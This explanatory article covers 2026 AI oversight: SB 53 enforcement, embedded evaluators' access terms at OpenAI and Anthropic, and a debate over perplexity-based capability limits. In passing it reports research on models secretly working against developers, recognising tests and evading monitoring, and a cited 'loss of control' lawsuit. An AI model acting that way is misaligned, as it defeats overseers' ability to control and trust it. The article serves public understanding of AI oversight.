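Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that just meets the law's $500 million revenue test, one maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. No regulator appears to have fined a company over a missing or inadequate release document.

The closest thing to a test case came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. It denied the accusation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

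This dispute shows that punishing companies for breaking their own promises rewards them for promising less. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal use, according to a list that Mowshowitz reprints. The framework a company publishes under the law shows which commitments it could be penalised for breaking.

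In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its conduct. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Assessors inside the companies

California officials mostly see summaries that the companies write. Outside assessors can examine the evidence behind those summaries, but usually only on terms the companies accept.

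Until recently those terms were restrictive. METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 was short, and Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review. Then, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

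Outsiders couldn't check METR's estimate of the research speed-up at Anthropic because the company had redacted most of the best evidence.

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, each with its own subject:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether the safeguards would notice |
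| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. None of the four will check benchmark scores, so the numbers most people see remain the least supervised part of a release.

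All four can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo has released the most detail about its terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and one on tests, internal use and detection. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions:

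- OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
- Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

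Apollo's access to OpenAI covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can also withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of Altman's promise. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and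 that they can ask to speak to other staff.

The restrictions on talking to staff are the most serious, because employees are most likely to know about problems that nobody thought to include in the agreed claims, like Anthropic's broken biological weapons filters. But OpenAI has less control over Apollo's reports than over its own system cards. Readers of those reports should look first for the list of redactions and refused confirmations.

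### Perplexity as a speed limit

Both companies' leaders also want to go beyond disclosure and agree on limits. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure came from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an earlier OpenAI post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

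Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a text that wasn't in its training data, one token at a time, and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The usual figure is the logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on for all n tokens. A perfect predictor would score 0. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, its log-perplexity would be about 1.03, with most of that coming from the third token. Log-perplexity is also called the loss, and companies measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and before reinforcement learning.

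OpenAI measures prediction loss on its own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants companies to agree not to cross a limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

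Unlike benchmark scores, perplexity doesn't depend on a harness or a grader, and it has tracked progress since GPT-2 while one benchmark after another saturated. A rule based on perplexity can also apply before anyone knows which dangerous abilities a model will have.

The question is urgent because pretraining loss has recently been falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older pace and less than five months at the newer one.

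That forecast has the usual problems of a trend line. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may also have changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict.

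### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the loss curve for Anthropic's models and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

It misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, as reported by IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

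| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Pachocki had already listed this weakness himself.

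The second drawback is that companies could game the limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a company could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. The limit would give companies, which want high scores at a launch, a reason to make their models look weak. A regulator would then have to look for the kind of deliberate underperformance that testers now worry about in models.

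Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Its larger models also have lower (better) misalignment scores, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores are weaker evidence because, as Kaplan acknowledges, more capable models are also better at recognising tests.

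Comparing companies is also difficult. Each measures loss on its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two loss curves but not their heights, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection. A shared test set would help, but the companies would have to agree on the text and on how to adjust for different tokenizers.

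Perplexity also saturates, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Pachocki expects that near this floor, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability. If he is right, limits set at equal intervals would allow a bigger jump in ability each time.

Kaplan would instead track a model's abilities after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would verify the figures. These measures are harder to game than one number, but a general index of abilities has its own faults, and most of the tests in Anthropic's version are private. The auditors would need enough access to rerun the tests, which OpenAI's current agreements don't cover.

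Pachocki's proposal did not specify a first limit or a date. Anthropic had already acted alone in late November, delaying pretraining of its next model by six weeks and citing concerns about AI improving itself.
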